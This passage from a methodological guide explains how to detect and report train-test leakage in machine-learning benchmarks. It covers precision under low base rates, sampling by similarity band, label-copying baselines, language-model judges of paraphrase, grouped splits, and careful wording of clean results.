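A baseline of clean text shows how often the check flags clean items, but not what share of flagged items are leaks, because that also depends on how common leaks are.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test items are leaked, and that a check catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 5% of the other items:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 18 | 2 | 20 |
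| Not leaked | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged items, or 27%, are leaks. Reporting that "6.7% of the test set is contaminated" would overstate the true rate of 2% more than threefold. If 200 items were leaked instead of 20, the same check would flag 180 leaks and 40 clean items, so 82% of the flagged items would be leaks.

For the same reason, detection scores from balanced experiments don't transfer to real datasets. Yang and colleagues tested their methods on equal numbers of matching and random pairs. The check in the example would get an F1 of 0.92 on such a test, but it gets 0.41 on the 1,000 items.

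In practice no one knows the first row of the table in advance. To estimate it, a person can divide the test items into score bands and read a sample from each, using a written definition of a leak. The results for the same 1,000 items might look like this:

| Best-match score | Test items | Items read | Leaks found | Estimated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 67 | 67 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 120 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
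| Below 0.6 | 813 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.8 catches an estimated 18 of 20 leaks, but the lowest band makes this estimate very uncertain. Finding no leaks in 100 items is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a leak rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 24 more leaks among the 813 items. The check would then have caught only 18 of 44 leaks, or 41%. Reading more low-scoring items narrows the range, but slowly.

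If the middle band contains many leaks, the cut-off should be lower. How much lower depends on the consequences of mistakes. If a person will read every flagged pair, a false alarm takes only a few minutes to dismiss, which justifies a low cut-off. If a program will delete flagged items automatically, false alarms remove good data.

Reading only each item's top bag-of-words match will also underestimate the number of misses, because a paraphrase may be further down the list. Low-scoring items, at least, therefore need candidates from another source, such as an embedding search. Another option is to add reworded test items to a copy of the training set and count how many the check finds. This gives a miss rate only for the kinds of rewording tried.

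### Copying the label of the best match

In a labelled dataset, giving each test item the label of its most similar training item and measuring the accuracy shows how well test labels can be predicted from similar training items. The accuracy means little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion.

Kambhatla and colleagues compared copying the label of the most similar training item with two baselines, random guessing and copying the label of the least similar item. On SST-2, copying from the most similar item was 30 points more accurate than random guessing and 54 points more accurate than copying from the least similar item. The least similar item is a misleading baseline here because its label was right only 25.1% of the time, less often than random guessing.

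Random guessing can also be too weak a baseline. On MRPC, a set of sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not, copying was right 62.7% of the time and random guessing 56.5%. The guesses followed the label distribution, and with two labels, 56.5% accuracy implies that the more common label makes up about 68% of the items. Always choosing that label would therefore have been more accurate than copying.

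High accuracy from copying the label of the most similar training text doesn't establish leakage, even if it far exceeds the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. On AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into four topics, copying was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 25.7% for guessing. Articles about the same sport share many words, so similar articles usually have the same topic even when neither is a copy of the other.

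A better comparison is between test items with close matches and those without. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, provides one for purchase records from two US states. Each record is a short description, such as the name of a battery pack, with a product code that a buyer assigned. One of the methods in the study copies the code of the training record with the highest TF-IDF cosine. After a random split, it chose these percentages of codes correctly at the finest level of detail:

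| Records | Description also in the training set | Description not in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| California purchase orders | 53.0 | 29.2 |
| Washington State purchases on Amazon | 95.9 | 73.9 |

Always choosing the most common code would be right only about 4% of the time in either dataset, so most of the success on new descriptions comes from ordinary resemblance between products. Accuracy is more than 20 points higher when the training data contains an identical description, although part of that gap may arise because new descriptions are harder to code.

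The table also shows that a perfect match doesn't always reveal the answer. In California, copying the code from an identical description was wrong almost half the time, because buyers often gave the same text different codes. Descriptions with conflicting codes account for 47.6% of the California records and 6.9% of the Washington records that have a code at the finest level.

Accuracy well below the baseline is also worth investigating, because the training set may contain edited copies with reversed labels, like the rewritten film reviews.

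### A second check for shared meaning

Word counts can't distinguish a paraphrase from another text on the same subject, so a person or a language model has to read the flagged pairs. For large datasets, Yang and colleagues use an embedding model to find the *k* training items closest to each test item, then a language model to check whether each of those items is a rewording of the test item. With 1,000 test items and *k* = 5, the language model checks 5,000 pairs, regardless of the size of the training set.

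The second step can change the result completely. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, checked public training sets while developing a cybersecurity model. They used a fairly high embedding cut-off of 0.8, because texts about security share so much vocabulary that unrelated ones score highly. These are the percentages of benchmark items with a match:

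| Training set | Benchmark | Matched by embedding | Confirmed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.0 | 4.4 |
| OpenOrca | GSM8K | 90.6 | 0.8 |
| Tülu 3 | HumanEval (programming) | 100 | 46.3 |
| Open-Platypus | MATH (competition mathematics) | 99.8 | 91.0 |

Someone who stopped after the first step would have reported that most of GSM8K was in Tülu 3. But the confirmed figures may be too low, because the language model judged only a subset of the matches. Open-Platypus is known to contain MATH problems, and a search for exact copies found 97.8% of the benchmark in it, more than the language model confirmed. A leakage check should therefore combine the results of the exact search with the judged matches.

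The judge can find leaks only among the pairs that the first step selects. Zou and colleagues gave a language model 190 pairs of training tasks and benchmark items, and it classified none as leaks. They had selected the pairs by shared words and symbols, taking at most 20 from each group of benchmark items. For GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, the model was given 15 pairs. This selection was sensible for finding close copies, but it would probably have missed a paraphrase with few shared words. Adding the pairs with the closest embeddings would have broadened the search.

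The judge's instructions also affect how many pairs count as leaks. Zou and colleagues count a pair as a leak if one task is a copy or minor paraphrase of the other, or if only the names differ and the distinctive structure is the same. Shared tools, terms and general methods don't count. With a broader definition, such as any two tasks that need the same algorithm, the judge would flag many more pairs.

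Elangovan and colleagues have a more basic objection to learned models, warning of a "chicken and egg problem" if a machine-learning model measures the similarity. One reading is that the check is meant to show whether test scores can be trusted, but the main reason to trust the similarity model is its own test scores. They consider word counts arguably adequate for detecting simple leakage.

Kambhatla and colleagues measured how often copying the nearest item's label gave the right answer on ANLI, a benchmark of deliberately difficult inferences. With a general-purpose embedding, it was right 35.3% of the time, barely better than guessing (33.9%). With an embedding from a model trained on ANLI, it was right 56.3% of the time, close to that model's own accuracy of 57.4%. Training had moved items with the same label closer together, so the high score reflects what the model had learned and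 is poor evidence that the original texts overlap.

This is a good reason not to look for leaks with the model under test or an embedding taken from it. It doesn't rule out using a different learned model as a judge, because people can label a sample of the same pairs and check the judge's decisions against those labels, which don't depend on any benchmark score.

The sample has to contain enough leaks to be informative. If only 2% of pairs are leaks, 50 random pairs will contain about one, and a judge that never reports a leak would agree with people on the other 49. It is better to choose pairs so that both answers are common, and to report missed leaks and wrongly flagged clean pairs separately. Even perfect agreement on a small sample leaves room for error. On a different task, deciding whether video subtitles supported an answer, Zhao and colleagues found that a language model and human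 checkers agreed on all 50 decisions examined, which is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. Two people should label the pairs independently, since some cases, such as problems that differ only in their numbers, depend on how a leak is defined.

With such a sample, the objection is much weaker for the judge. It still applies to the embedding search, because no person reviews the pairs that the search misses. Selecting some candidates by word counts and others by embedding reduces this risk, since the two methods tend to miss different pairs.

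### Removing items, grouping or reporting by band

The first step is to work out how much the leaks could change the score. In the invented case, 20 leaks among 1,000 items can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points. If the model gets 95% of the leaked items and 60% of the others right, its overall accuracy is 60.7%, which is 0.7 points too high. Removing all 67 flagged items would lower it to 60.1% but would also discard 49 clean items. Reading the flagged items first and removing only the 18 leaks would have almost the same effect on the score.

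When leaks are few and retraining is affordable, it is best to remove the leaked items from the training set, because the test set then stays the same and its scores remain comparable with earlier ones. If retraining is too expensive, evaluators can remove the confirmed leaks from the test set and report the score with and without them.

Removing items one by one is a poor solution when the leaks have a common cause, such as repeated purchases. In Gupta's data, about 61% of test records had a description that was also in the training set after a random split. Ignoring capitals and punctuation made little difference in Washington, where 60.6% matched exactly, and a modest one in California, where 54.7% did. A grouped split kept all records with the same description on one side. The table shows the accuracy of four methods at the finest level of detail, in percent:

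| Method | California, random split | California, grouped split | Washington, random split | Washington, grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 45.9 | 40.8 | 78.9 | 76.4 |
| Most similar average for a code | 23.3 | 21.9 | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| Copying the most similar record's code | 43.0 | 34.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| DistilBERT (a small language model) | 43.8 | 40.4 | 87.1 | 83.0 |

The first three methods compare weighted counts of words and word pairs. The random split overstated their accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points across both states and four levels of detail. Copying lost the most accuracy, as expected, because it just returns the duplicate's code. DistilBERT lost 3.4 points in California and 4.1 in Washington.

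Because the methods differ, no one can correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount. Leakage can also hide which method is better. In Washington, copying and DistilBERT scored almost the same on the random split, but DistilBERT led by 3.6 points on the grouped split. It also led when Gupta split the records by date (by 3.5 points) or by supplier (by 2.3 points). Each DistilBERT result comes from a single training run, so the exact margins could change if the experiment were repeated.

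Removing every matched test record would have given a different score from grouping. For California, DistilBERT scores 43.8% on all test records after the random split, 29.6% on only those whose descriptions were not in the training set, and 40.4% with the grouped split. The model had seen none of the descriptions in the last two cases, yet the scores differ by almost 11 points. This is probably because the records left after removal are mostly for products bought only once, which tend to be unusual, while the grouped test set also includes common products. Gupta adds that the grouped training set is more varied, which helps the model.

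The most useful score depends on how people will use the model. Gupta describes a commercial product that looks up known descriptions first and uses a model only when there is no match. The score on unseen descriptions after a random split is closest to that use. On the California data, that score was 31.9% for naive Bayes and 34.8% for copying with embeddings. Reviewers at three organizations accepted 32.4% of 1,084 suggestions from the product. The grouped score for naive Bayes, 40.8%, would have been too high an estimate.

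The close agreement may be partly luck. The organizations use different categories from the benchmark, and their individual acceptance rates varied by about nine points. Gupta also founded the company that sells the product, and the figures were not independently checked, though the public benchmark doesn't depend on them.

A business that will run a single model on all of next year's purchases will see repeated items, so a split by date suits it better than one that removes all repetition. After the split by date, about half of the California test records and a quarter of the Washington ones still had descriptions that also appeared in the training set.

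If no one can retrain a model, reporting its scores by similarity band is often the only option. As the DistilBERT figures show, the score in the least similar band isn't a reliable estimate of the score the model would have had without leakage.

These methods can also be combined. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) first removed training patents from the same family (a set of filings for one invention) as a validation or test patent, then looked for remaining pairs with a TF-IDF cosine above 0.95. Family records can identify related patents that share few words, and the cosine check can find copies that the records don't link.

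### Reporting a clean result

In three papers from 2026, the description of a clean result goes further than the check supports. Zhao and colleagues report that no test question reached a similarity of 0.8 with any training question or subtitle passage, "ruling out trivial lexical leakage". This is fair for the training questions, which are the same kind of text as the test questions, but the cut-off was too high to find anything in the subtitles. With plain counts and no repeated words, a 20-word question quoted in full in a 220-word passage has a similarity of √(20/220), or 0.30. The question would need at least 141 words to reach 0.8. TF-IDF changes the exact numbers, but a short quotation would still score far below 0.8. Containment would have been a better measure for the subtitles.

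Yousefiramandi and Cooney state that after their two filters "no train/test pair originates from the same underlying invention". A similarity cut-off of 0.95 can't establish that. If all words have equal weight and none repeats, replacing 11 words in a 200-word abstract lowers the similarity to 189/200, or 0.945, so the pair passes the similarity filter. The family records should catch most related patents, but two filings for one invention could be missing from the records and also worded differently enough to pass. The filters do support the narrower claim in an appendix that no training patent shares a family identifier with a validation or test patent, or is a near-duplicate of one by the TF-IDF measure.

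They also report that the highest remaining score between a computer-generated training text and a real test patent was 0.91, and the mean was 0.27. The maximum is more useful, because readers can see from it that at least one pair just below the cut-off is worth reading. A further search with embeddings found no such pair above 0.88.

Zou and colleagues word their conclusion more carefully. They set no TF-IDF cut-off, list the highest score and the number of pairs reviewed for each benchmark, and conclude that their comparisons of task descriptions found no evidence of reuse. Readers can see what was compared and how few pairs the language model read.

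A clean result from a word-count check could be reported like this:

> None of the 1,000 test items had a unigram cosine of 0.8 or more (plain counts, stop words kept) with any of the 20,000 training items, which are of similar length. The training set is therefore unlikely to contain a copy of a whole test item with fewer than about a fifth of its words replaced. This check does not rule out paraphrases, translations or shorter excerpts.

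The settings in brackets let someone else repeat the check. The limit of a fifth follows from the cut-off of 0.8, and a cut-off of 0.95 would make it a twentieth. If a person or a language model also read the highest-scoring pairs, the report should include how many they read, how they chose them and how many leaks they found.
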